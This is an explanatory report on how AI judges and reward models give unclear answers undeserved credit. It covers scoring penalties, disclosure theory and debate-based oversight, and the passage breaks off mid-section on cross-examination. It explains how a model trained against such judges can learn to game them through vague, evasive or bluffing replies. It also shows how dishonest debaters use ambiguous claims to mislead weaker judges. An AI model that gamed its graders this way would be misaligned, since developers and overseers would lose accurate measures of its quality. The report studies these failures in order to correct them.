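# Benefit-of-the-doubt bias: how AI judges score vague, hedged and evasive answers

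## What the bias is and how it differs from general leniency

Benefit-of-the-doubt bias is a fault in automated grading in which a grader gives unclear answers more credit than careful graders would. The automated graders are large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and they mostly grade the output of other language models. Developers use the grades to compare models and to train them, so the bias can distort measurements of a model's quality and teach the model to be vague.

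### Judges and reward models

A judge is a language model that scores, compares, or passes or fails another model's outputs. Its prompt contains the question, the answer and some instructions, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria to check one by one), and it responds with a verdict. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts verdicts by format: a number on a scale such as 1 to 10, a yes or no, a choice between two answers or, more rarely, a pick from a longer list.

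The most important distinction here is between scoring one answer and comparing two. A judge scoring one answer has to measure it against some standard, while a judge comparing two only has to say which is better. It therefore picks a winner even when both are bad, unless the prompt allows a tie. Gu and colleagues note that some prompts also let the judge distinguish "both good" from "both bad".

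Scoring answers separately and comparing them in pairs go wrong in different ways. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave paired answers nearly the same marks when scoring them separately, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten. When asked to compare the same answers, they still picked winners, and on many questions the winner changed from one run to the next. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which direct comparison recovered differences that separate scores had hidden. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, and two responses tied 67 per cent of the time. Comparison also seems easier to fool. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), adding features that judges favour but that don't improve quality flipped about 35 per cent of the comparisons, against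 9 per cent of the separate scores.

A reward model is a more specialised grader. Developers train it on preference data, meaning pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better, and it learns to give any single answer a number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the numbers to the comparisons like this:

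$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two answers' scores. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability that a grader will prefer A is about 73 per cent. Adding a hundred to every score would not change the probabilities, because the formula uses only the gap between scores. A reward model therefore scores one answer at a time but learns only from comparisons, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device". Developers then train another model, the policy, to write answers that score highly. If the people or judges who marked the pairs favoured vague answers, vague answers will tend to get higher scores from the reward model too.

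Tripathi and colleagues point out that language models already widely replace human labellers in both training and evaluation. Scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot fully check themselves, would rely on them even more. A 2022 definition quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes it as the problem of "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills". Most proposals have a weaker system supervise a stronger one, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identifies getting a reliable reward signal as a central difficulty. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading lab using the more elaborate protocols in production. But all of these proposals need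 a judge whose verdicts reflect quality, and many need a reward model that turns those verdicts into a signal a policy can learn from. A judge weaker than the model it grades often cannot work out the right answer for itself, so it has to rely on the text it is given, and an unclear text contains very little that it can identify as wrong.

### Five answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a model, "In what year was the Peace of Westphalia signed?" The correct answer is 1648. On 24 October of that year, diplomats signed the two treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War. The model might give any of these five replies.

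| Reply | Kind | What could show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "1648" | specific | any other year |
| "probably 1648" | hedged | any other year |
| "in the seventeenth century" | vague | only a year outside that century |
| "historians discuss several dates" | evasive | nothing about the year |
| "I don't know" | abstention | nothing about the year |

A hedged answer makes a specific claim and marks it as uncertain, whereas a vague answer makes a claim too unspecific for the facts to contradict. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) notes that a word like "probably" leaves the factual claim unchanged, while a coarser answer changes it. If the diplomats had signed in 1659, "probably 1648" would be just as false as "1648", but "in the seventeenth century" would still be true. Vagueness comes in degrees, since "in the seventeenth century"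 rules out 1559 and "some time in European history" does not.

The evasive reply doesn't take a position on the question. It is partly true, because Spain and the Dutch Republic signed a separate peace in Münster in January 1648, months before the October treaties, and a generous grader could give it credit for that. But all of these treaties were signed in 1648, so the separate peace doesn't justify leaving out the year.

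Researchers who study political interviews make much the same distinctions. *PolERo* (2026), a study of evasion in Romanian politics, adopts a 2024 scheme that sorts replies into clear replies, ambivalent replies and clear non-replies. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which uses a language model to apply that scheme's finer labels, defines a "general" reply as one that lacks the requested specificity and a "deflection" as one that starts on topic and then makes a different point. The first label fits "in the seventeenth century", the second fits "historians discuss several dates", and both belong to the ambivalent class. "I don't know" counts as a clear non-reply, which seems right because nobody can mistake an open abstention for an answer, though it may be useless. An unclear answer, then, is a vague or evasive one. Hedged answers and abstentions are clear, and how a judge treats them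 is a separate matter.

Of the five answers, "1648" deserves credit on any task. "Probably 1648" also deserves credit if the grader is checking facts, though a grader who also scores confidence might deduct points if the speaker had good reason to be sure. It is hard to think of a factual quiz on which "historians discuss several dates" should earn anything. "I don't know" conveys no information about the treaty, but many graders will rightly prefer it to a wrong year.

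"In the seventeenth century" is the hard answer to score, because how much detail an answer needs can depend on the question and who is asking. Breck, Burger and colleagues describe this problem in *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*, having met it while building an automatic scorer for an early question-answering contest. "1799", "the 18th century" and "the second millennium" are all true answers to "When did George Washington die?", but they thought only the first, and possibly the second, desirable. "When did George Washington live?" might call for a different level of detail. A history examiner who asks for a year should give little or no credit for the century, while a museum visitor trying to place a painting may need only the century.

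One way out is to keep two marks. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) counts a correct coarse answer as fully accurate and then gives it a lower mark for informativeness, with a dial that sets how fast the second mark falls as answers get coarser. Ellinger and Groh fold everything into a single number. They start from ignorance within a window of 1,000 years and measure, on a logarithmic scale, how far an answer narrows it:

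$$\text{score} = \frac{\log(1000/w)}{\log(1000 \times 365)}$$

where $w$ is the width of the answer in years. A correct day scores 1, a correct year 0.54 and a correct century 0.18. No answer scores 0 and a wrong answer −1, however specific it is. Their instructions for telling answers from non-answers count a hedged candidate as an answer and irrelevant text as none, so on this scale our five replies would earn 0.54, 0.54, 0.18, 0 and 0.

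The penalty for errors affects how specific an answer should be. Under these scores, a model that is certain of the century but unsure of the year should name a year only if it is at least 77 per cent sure of it. With no penalty for errors, the threshold drops to about 33 per cent. The choice of penalty can also reverse a ranking of models. Ellinger and Groh trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, to match the detail of its answers to its confidence. On questions about dates, with the scores multiplied by 100, training lowered its result from 59.0 to 57.0 when errors were not penalised and raised it from 20.0 to 37.5 when each error lost a full point. Whether a grader is being lenient when it credits the century therefore depends on what the task needs and how serious a mistake would be.

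### Measuring the bias

This report uses its own working definition of the bias, which is $g - h$ for a set of unclear answers. Here $g$ is the share of those answers that the judge credits, and $h$ is the share that careful graders credit when they have the same question and instructions and enough time to check. If the judge credits 60 of 100 unclear answers and careful graders credit 20, the bias is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, or 40 percentage points. The definition subtracts $h$ because some vague answers do deserve credit. For a judge that gives marks, average marks can replace the shares. For a judge that compares answers, $g$ and $h$ become the rates at which the judge and the careful graders prefer the unclear answer to the same rival. The rival has to stay fixed because the right verdict depends on it. If the correct answer is 1648, "in the seventeenth century" should beat "1659" but lose to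 "1648".

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, use a quantity of the same form, the share of outputs that a judge puts in some category minus the share that people put there. Their work also suggests caution about $h$, because a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable has to pick one if the form offers nothing else, and the doubt goes unrecorded. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, and the judge selected by the usual validation methods performed 34 per cent worse than the one selected after allowing for such doubt. This problem is likely to be common with unclear answers. An $h$ based on one grader choosing between "yes" and "no" is therefore unreliable, and several graders with a "maybe" option would give a better one.

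Leniency is a judge's general tendency to pass answers that careful graders would fail. Plainly wrong answers, such as "1748", give the clearest measure of it, because every pass is an error. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports a "strong positive bias" even in the latest models, but leniency on wrong answers does not show how a judge treats unclear ones.

In a hypothetical example, two judges each grade 100 unclear answers and 100 plainly wrong ones. Careful graders would accept 20 of the unclear answers and none of the wrong ones. Judge A accepts those 20, another 40 unclear answers and no wrong ones, so its bias is 40 points and its leniency is zero. Judge B accepts the same 20 unclear answers and no others, plus 40 of the wrong ones, so its bias is zero and its leniency is 40 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of unacceptable answers that a judge accepts. Each judge accepts 40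 of the 180 unacceptable answers (80 unclear and 100 wrong), so this rate is 22 per cent for both and doesn't show that their errors differ.

Because $g - h$ is a net figure, it can miss errors that cancel out. If 20 unclear answers deserve credit and a judge credits 20 others instead, the measured bias is zero, so it helps to also check agreement answer by answer.

The difference can also be negative. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of its authors checked a judge's verdicts on a model's answers to questions about statutes. The judge rejected 15 per cent of the answers that people accepted and passed only 3 per cent of those that people rejected. The paper's example of a typical mistake is a factually consistent but underspecified answer that the judge marked incorrect and a person would have marked correct. The counts do not separate underspecified answers from the rest, so they suggest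 that $g - h$ is negative but do not show its size. They are enough to show that judges do not always favour vague answers.

### When the rubric is the unclear part

Sometimes the answer is clear but the grading rule can be read in two ways. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a case from the Thai bar exam. A candidate reached the right result on both parts of a question but never cited the section of the code that supplies the exception. Three human examiners gave the answer scores of 1, 7 and 8. They agreed on what the candidate had written but not on whether the missing citation spoiled the reasoning, and the grading regulation did not settle the question. Three language models took a middle position, calling the reasoning acceptable.

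*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) separates two ways in which the words of a rubric can be unclear. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it may mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no sharp cutoff. A definition can remove the ambiguity, but borderline cases remain, and a judge that must return a label has to decide them somehow.

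AI judges often pick a winner when the rubric does not determine one, without saying so. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, showed six judges only a list of which answer had won on each of five criteria. They told the judges to call a case undetermined if each answer had won on at least one criterion. The judges handled every easy case correctly, but named a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. In a further test, three models with step-by-step reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. But reasoning cannot supply a rule for weighing the criteria if the rubric does not include one. In 400 such cases, GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, failed to state the assumption behind its choice 29.8 per cent of the time.

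These cases involve no unclear answers, so they aren't benefit-of-the-doubt bias. The two problems overlap when a rubric has no rule for unclear answers. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) had models grade exams under a stricter and a more permissive policy, and the stricter one deducted marks for ambiguous notation. If a judge follows the permissive policy and the human graders follow the strict one, $g - h$ will be positive because they disagree about policy. An instruction to "accept any correct answer" has the same problem in the Westphalia question, because the century is correct but the instruction doesn't settle how much credit it earns. Deciding that before anyone computes $g$ or $h$ avoids the problem.

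### Charity toward a speaker

Giving a speaker the benefit of the doubt is usually sensible. If you ask a friend when the Peace of Westphalia was signed and she says "in the seventeenth century", you will assume she is telling you as much as she knows. Ellinger and Groh note that linguists have found that people choose how much detail to give according to what they know and what the conversation needs, so you can infer something about what she knows from how vague her reply is. A teacher who reads a garbled sentence in its best sense makes a similar inference, and is often right about what the student meant.

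That charity assumes that the speaker chose the words to inform the listener. A model in training produces words because similar words have scored well. "In the seventeenth century" may come from a model that can't give a more precise date, or from one that could have answered 1648 but has learned that naming only the century is less likely to be marked wrong. The judge receives the same four words either way. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading in law, lists as a known fault that judges reward "whatever an optimizer learns about their disposition".

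Optimisation also changes the answers that reach the judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that an optimised policy can shift the distribution of future comparisons. Suppose a judge has a bias of 40 points and 5 per cent of a model's answers are unclear. The bias then adds 2 points to the model's overall pass rate, which most people would not notice. If training raises the unclear share to 50 per cent, the same bias adds 20 points. $g$ is also unlikely to stay the same, because training favours the unclear answers that this judge credits.

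## Why crediting unclear answers rewards evasion

Take a question that a model would answer correctly with probability $p$. If a judge gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and can tell the two apart, a model that commits to an answer earns $p$ points on average. A vague or evasive reply earns $g$, the share of unclear answers that the judge credits. Being unclear therefore pays whenever

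$$g > p$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $g = 0.5$, a model averages 0.4 points per question by committing to an answer and 0.5 by being vague. It scores higher by never committing, even though it would have been right four times in ten.

Vague replies start to outscore direct answers on the hardest questions, because $p$ is lowest there. In the made-up example below, a model gets four equally common kinds of question and gives whichever reply the judge scores higher. The judge credits half of its vague replies, while careful graders would credit a fifth.

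| Chance of being right | Score for committing | Reply the judge scores higher | Judge's score | Careful graders' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | specific | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | specific | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | vague | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | vague | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.55 | | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Compared with always committing, the model gains 10 points out of 100 from the judge and loses 5 from the careful graders. The whole loss comes from the questions with $p = 0.4$. Where $p = 0.2$, careful graders would give a vague reply as much credit as a guess, so being vague doesn't lower the model's score from them. In general, the bias changes which reply is best only when $p$ lies between $h$, the share of vague replies that careful graders credit, and $g$. The width of that range, $g - h$, is the bias.

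This treats $g$ as the same for every question, which probably makes the judge look better than it is. If the judge can't answer the hard questions either, $g$ may well be highest where $p$ is lowest.

A model can learn to give vague replies because they scored better in training, even if it doesn't know $p$ and has no plan.

Long answers lower $p$ too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) suggests one way to grade an open-ended response such as a biography: count it as an error if it contains even one falsehood. Under that rule, a biography with 20 independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true, has only a 36 per cent chance of passing. If the model makes ten of the claims too vague to be contradicted, the chance rises to 60 per cent. The paper adds that it would be natural to count degrees of error instead, which would soften the effect. In debate,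 where two models argue before a judge, an opponent is also looking for mistakes, so ambiguity can help a model there as well.

If the judge is generally lenient and also passes a share $f$ of wrong answers, committing to an answer earns $p + (1-p)f$, which makes guessing more attractive. The two hypothetical judges described earlier each wrongly accepted 40 of the 180 unacceptable answers. Judge A's errors were all on unclear answers, and it credited 60 of the 100 unclear answers, so a model does better by being vague whenever its chance of being right is below 60 per cent. Judge B's errors were all on the 100 plainly wrong answers, and it credited only 20 of the unclear ones. Under judge B, even a guess that is certain to be wrong earns an average of 0.4, twice what vagueness earns. The two judges have the same false-positive rate, but training against judge A would encourage vagueness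 and training against judge B would encourage bluffing.

When a judge compares answers in pairs, a vague but true answer should lose to a specific answer that is right and beat one that is wrong. If the specific answer is right with probability $p$, the vague one should win with probability $1-p$. At $p = 0.4$, it wins 60 per cent of the time even if the judge is perfect. If the judge also prefers the vague answer to a right one in a fifth of cases, the vague answer wins more than half the time until $p$ reaches 0.625, compared with 0.5 under a perfect judge.

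### Penalties for wrong answers

Most tests of language models encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations, the confident and plausible falsehoods that models produce, to tests that reward them. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, while an abstention earns nothing. The researchers prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

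Their analysis in effect sets $g$ to zero. They contrast a bluff such as "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". Under strict right-or-wrong grading, the bluff is the better choice because the season earns nothing. But if a judge accepts the season, the vague answer can become the better choice. In the tenth benchmark, WildBench, a model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a reply that is fair but has problems, such as factual errors or missing key information. A vague reply could therefore fall in the same band as a false one, and Kalai and colleagues note that "I don't know" might get only 3 or 4.

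The usual remedy for guessing is to deduct marks for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) did this in AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions whose index runs from −100 to 100. Each error cancels a correct answer, so a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores 0. Such penalties can change which model ranks higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if a point is deducted for each error, it scores −56.2 and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8.

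A penalty of $w$ points for each wrong answer changes the value of committing to

$$p - (1-p)w$$

At $p = 0.4$ and $w = 1$, that is −0.2. If the judge credits half of unclear replies and gives the rest zero, vagueness still earns 0.5, so its lead over committing has grown from 0.1 to 0.7. The penalty was meant to discourage guesses, and it does, but it also makes vagueness more attractive. The model now does better by committing only if

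$$p > \frac{g + w}{1 + w}$$

The table gives that threshold for several penalties.

| Penalty for an error | Threshold if unclear replies earn nothing | Threshold if the judge credits half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 95% |

The same effect raised the threshold for naming the year of the Peace of Westphalia from 33 to 77 per cent confidence, but in that case giving only the century deserved partial credit because it was true and somewhat informative. With a biased judge, the model can withhold a year it is 80 per cent sure of and receive credit that no careful grader would give.

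Removing the credit returns the thresholds to the middle column. At $p = 0.4$ and $w = 1$ the model still shouldn't commit, but being vague no longer earns it more than saying "I don't know". It will commit once $p$ exceeds 0.5, as whoever set the penalty intended.

### The confidence-target rule

Penalties work better when the model knows about them. Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs $t/(1-t)$. Answering then beats abstaining when

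$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying through by $1-t$ gives $p - t > 0$, so the model should answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated target. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. The 2025 paper gives 2 for a target of 0.75, a slip that the 2026 version corrects. With a target of 0, the rule becomes ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

The 2026 paper expresses the same rule with different scores, giving 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives the earlier scores, so the incentives are identical. Kalai and colleagues prefer this form because it is easier to follow. If abstaining earns 75 per cent credit, guessing raises your expected score only when you are more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

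A test of the idea on four leading models of the time used a simple way of reducing hallucinations. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Under ordinary grading the method looked harmful, cutting Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA from 71 to 61 per cent. When the question stated a rule equivalent to losing a point per error, the method raised the same model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also helped the other three. Stating higher targets made the models abstain more, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

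A model that answered every one of those questions vaguely would score 0.5 at any penalty if the judge credited half of its replies and treated the rest as abstentions. At a penalty of 1, that would beat three of the four real models, which scored 0.30, 0.26 and 0.17 even with the improved method. SimpleQA's own grader probably credits far fewer vague replies than this because it compares each reply with a known answer, but a judge without known answers can't make that check.

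The rule sorts replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining, but a vague answer can end up in any of the three. Kalai and colleagues call this scheme "a false trichotomy" in their 2025 paper, and list hedging, omitting details and asking questions as other ways to signal uncertainty. They say the 2026 version sidesteps the problem of responses with several vague claims. The average score depends heavily on how a judge classifies the vague answers it doesn't credit. With $p = 0.4$, $g = 0.5$ and a target of 0.75, the average scores are as follows.

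| Reply | Average score |
|---|---|
| specific | −1.4 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |
| vague, with uncredited replies counted as abstentions | 0.5 |
| vague, with uncredited replies counted as errors | −1 |

If the judge counts an uncredited vague reply as an abstention, a vague reply can earn a point and never scores worse than "I don't know". On average, it therefore beats an honest abstention for any $g$ above zero. If the judge counts the uncredited reply as an error, it carries the same penalty as a wrong guess. Being vague then beats abstaining only if $g$ is above the target. Otherwise, a model that doesn't know the answer does best to say so.

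Many national exams have used similar penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. In a multiple-choice section, a candidate can only pick an option or leave a blank, but a model writing a free-form answer can avoid the penalty by being vague instead of openly abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which summarises the 2025 paper, correctly argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models "can abstain when uncertain". But a model will learn to abstain openly only if vague answers don't score higher.

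### Assuming the worst about what is missing

Economists have studied what happens when readers give silence no benefit of the doubt. The main result, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published independently in 1981, is that a seller who knows a product's quality will reveal it without being forced to if buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. This reasoning is called unravelling, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises it as a chain that starts with the firm that has the best news.

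Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The seller can prove the quality with a certificate or stay silent, and the buyer pays a price equal to the quality they expect.

1. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would pay 3, the average. A seller with quality 5 does better by showing the certificate.
2. Silence now means that the quality is 4 or lower, so the buyer pays 2.5 for it. A seller with quality 4 shows the certificate.
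3. Silence now means 3 or lower and earns 2. A seller with quality 3 shows the certificate.
4. Silence now means 1 or 2 and earns 1.5. A seller with quality 2 shows the certificate.
5. Only quality 1 is left. The buyer pays 1 for silence, and that seller gains nothing by hiding.

The buyer ends up correctly assuming that every silent seller has the lowest quality. If the buyer instead kept paying silent sellers 3 out of charity, sellers with quality 4 or 5 would still show their certificates, but those with quality 1 or 2 would hide theirs. Like $g$ for a judge, this price sets the point below which staying silent is better than revealing.

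A judge could treat a missing detail as a sign that the model doesn't know it. If a model answers "in the seventeenth century" when asked what year diplomats signed the Peace of Westphalia, the judge would assume that it can't name the year and mark it down. A model that does know the year would lose marks by leaving it out, so it would say 1648. Assuming that the model has a good reason for leaving out the year removes this incentive.

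The argument depends on several assumptions. The seller must know the quality, the buyer must know that the seller knows it, and revealing it must cost nothing. The seller can stay silent but can't lie, because the certificate is proof. And both sides must agree on what counts as good news. In *Silence is Safest*, that last assumption fails because the sender doesn't know what the audience prefers. Similarly, when a model can't tell which side of a disputed question a judge favours, an evasive reply may be its safest choice even if it has a clear answer.

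Readers also have to be sceptical enough, and people often aren't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory game. A sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver had to act on the disclosure or the silence. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, so the unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers judged silence too generously, in both their actions and their stated beliefs. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs.

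Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when participants didn't get repeated feedback. A buyer who keeps discovering that silent sellers had poor products can learn to pay less. A judge model usually gets no feedback on what a vague answer concealed, and even if it did, its next verdict wouldn't change unless a developer changed its prompt or retrained it. The policy, meanwhile, gets a score for every reply. The experiment tested people, not language models, so it can't show how sceptical any particular judge is, but it is a reason not to assume that judges are sceptical.

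### When the speaker doesn't know either

A seller with a certificate knows the quality of the product, but a model often doesn't know the answer, which weakens the case for assuming the worst. In the example above, suppose that half the sellers have never had their product tested and so have no certificate to show. Their products average 3. The buyer can't tell them from sellers who are hiding a bad result, so a fair price for a product sold without a certificate is about 2.57. Sellers with certified quality 3 or higher still reveal it. Those with 1 or 2 now stay silent permanently, because the untested sellers keep the price without a certificate above what revealing a 1 or 2 would earn.

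One model may answer "in the seventeenth century" because it can't give a more exact date, while another could answer "1648" but withholds it. If a judge can't tell them apart and gives both the average of the scores they deserve, it is fair overall, but the score is too high for the model that withholds the date and too low for the honest one. If the judge assumes that any such answer is evasive, it treats the honest model as though it were hiding something.

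A harsh judge may not make a model honest, because the model can lie, unlike the seller with a certificate. If giving only the century earns nothing and a wrong year loses no points, a model that doesn't know the year should invent one. This is the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe. A penalty for errors makes "I don't know" the better reply, but only if the judge can recognise errors. With a target of 0.75 and a judge that passes four out of five wrong answers, a model with a 40 per cent chance of being right earns 0.52 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Refusing credit to vague answers would then push the model to bluff instead.

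## Ambiguity as a winning strategy in debate

A judge weaker than the model it grades often can't recognise wrong answers. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is one way to help. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides which is right. The judge doesn't have to find the mistakes alone, because each debater gains by pointing out the other's. The hope is that honesty becomes the best strategy if developers train the debaters to win. For that to happen, lying has to be harder than refuting a lie. An ambiguous claim is hard to refute because the opponent first has to establish what it means.

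### Experiments with human debaters

In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people standing in for the AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how one debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and tried to mislead the judge. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts.

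The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They set the target that high to give honesty a clear, systematic advantage. Their early debates, in which the two sides took turns writing whatever they liked in up to 350 characters, left them far from confident that judges could meet this target. Even very capable judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable.

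Much of the trouble came from dishonest debaters evading questions. They ignored them, pretended to misunderstand them or complained that they were too imprecise to answer. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater understood the question but stalled by asking what "the density varying" meant, and added a question of their own to take control of the discussion. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. They also couldn't easily penalize a request for clarification, because an honest person might well have made the same one.

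The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. Each debater supported a position with two to four short claims, the opponent raised objections to them, and one disputed objection became the subject of the next round. The judge decided the whole debate on the final round, which was supposed to concern a claim narrow enough to check. This format made it harder to change the subject but made the wording of each claim much more important. A debater's whole argument in a round had to fit into 250 characters, and many of its terms had more than one meaning.

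### One claim with two readings

Suppose a dishonest debater wants to establish a false conclusion, Y, and argues as follows.

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.
3. Therefore Y is true.

A debater can argue for a conclusion Y in two steps, claiming first that X is true and then that X implies Y, where X is a statement with two readings. X is true on the first reading but doesn't imply Y, while on the second it implies Y but is false. If the opponent challenges the first step, the debater claims to have meant the first reading, and if the opponent challenges the second step, the second reading. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and then carries on as if they had defended the bold one.

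The main example comes from a debate about an iceberg containing a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Displacement" here means the volume of water an object pushes aside. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and air weighs almost nothing, so letting the air out should leave the water level where it was.

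An example with made-up numbers shows where the argument goes wrong. An iceberg has one cubic metre of ice weighing 900 kilograms and a further 0.2 cubic metres of air trapped below the waterline. To float, it must displace 0.9 cubic metres of water. At first, 0.7 cubic metres of submerged ice and the trapped air displace that amount together. Once water has replaced the air, only the ice displaces water, so it sinks until 0.9 cubic metres of it are submerged.

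| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water rise? |
|---|---|---|
| only the ice | yes, from 0.7 to 0.9 | not necessarily, because the ice may just be replacing air |
| the ice and the trapped air | no, it stays at 0.9 | yes |

The argument is sound only if the same meaning has a "yes" in both columns, and neither meaning does. The dishonest debater combines one "yes" from each row instead.

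The iceberg claim can be contradicted, unlike a vague answer such as "in the seventeenth century". It is false on one reading and useless on the other, so it succeeds only if the judge charitably reads it one way at one step of the argument and the other way at another. Each reading is reasonable by itself, so a judge who considers the steps one at a time may never notice the switch.

The honest debater can point out the ambiguity, but this takes up space. The sample explanation in the writeup is about 220 characters long, close to the limit for a debater's whole argument in a round. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't reliably work, even though volume and displacement are fairly easy for a judge to understand. They expected the problem to be much worse with unfamiliar concepts.

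### Why the judge can't punish ambiguity

A rule that whoever says something ambiguous loses would also penalize honest debaters, because they say ambiguous things too. In the iceberg debate, an honest debater might say that "the iceberg's displacement stays the same", which is true of the ice and air together but false of the ice alone. The dishonest claim is ambiguous in exactly the same way.

The phrase has other meanings as well. Barnes and colleagues point out that "displacement" could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the volume of water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, and could even include displaced air. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the slightly smaller downward force left after subtracting the iceberg's buoyancy in air. A judge who doesn't know the physics can't tell which of these differences matter. A rule against ambiguity would therefore give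 the dishonest debater another way to win, by objecting to the honest debater's wording.

If a claim has only two readings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent means. This becomes impractical with more ambiguous terms, since five terms with two meanings each allow 32 combinations. When the judge can't follow any more definitions, at least two readings remain, and the dishonest debater can keep choosing between them.

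The problem has an exact version in debates about computations. Suppose a debater makes a false claim about how a computation of about a million steps ends. The opponent can ask for the state of the computation at the halfway point, see which half contains an error, and ask again about the middle of that half. After 20 rounds, only one step is left, and the judge can check it. But this method works only if the debaters can write out each state in full. If a state is too long for the judge to read, they have to describe it loosely. A loose description of the middle state may fit the first half on one reading and the second half on another, even if no reading fits both. The honest debater knows there is an error but can't tell which half to attack.

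For this reason, the basic form of debate can't settle every question that has a step-by-step answer. In theory, with ideal debaters and a judge limited to quick computations, it can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer using a reasonable amount of memory.

### Cross-examining copies

To remedy this, the team let debaters cross-examine copies of each other. A debater who wants to know what a claim means can question a copy of the opponent as it was when the opponent made the claim. The copy hasn't seen the later debate, so it can't tailor its answer to the coming attack, and it can't communicate with other copies. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes up the judge's time only if a debater quotes from it. Questions and answers can each be up to 200 characters, and the questioner can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer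 to show.

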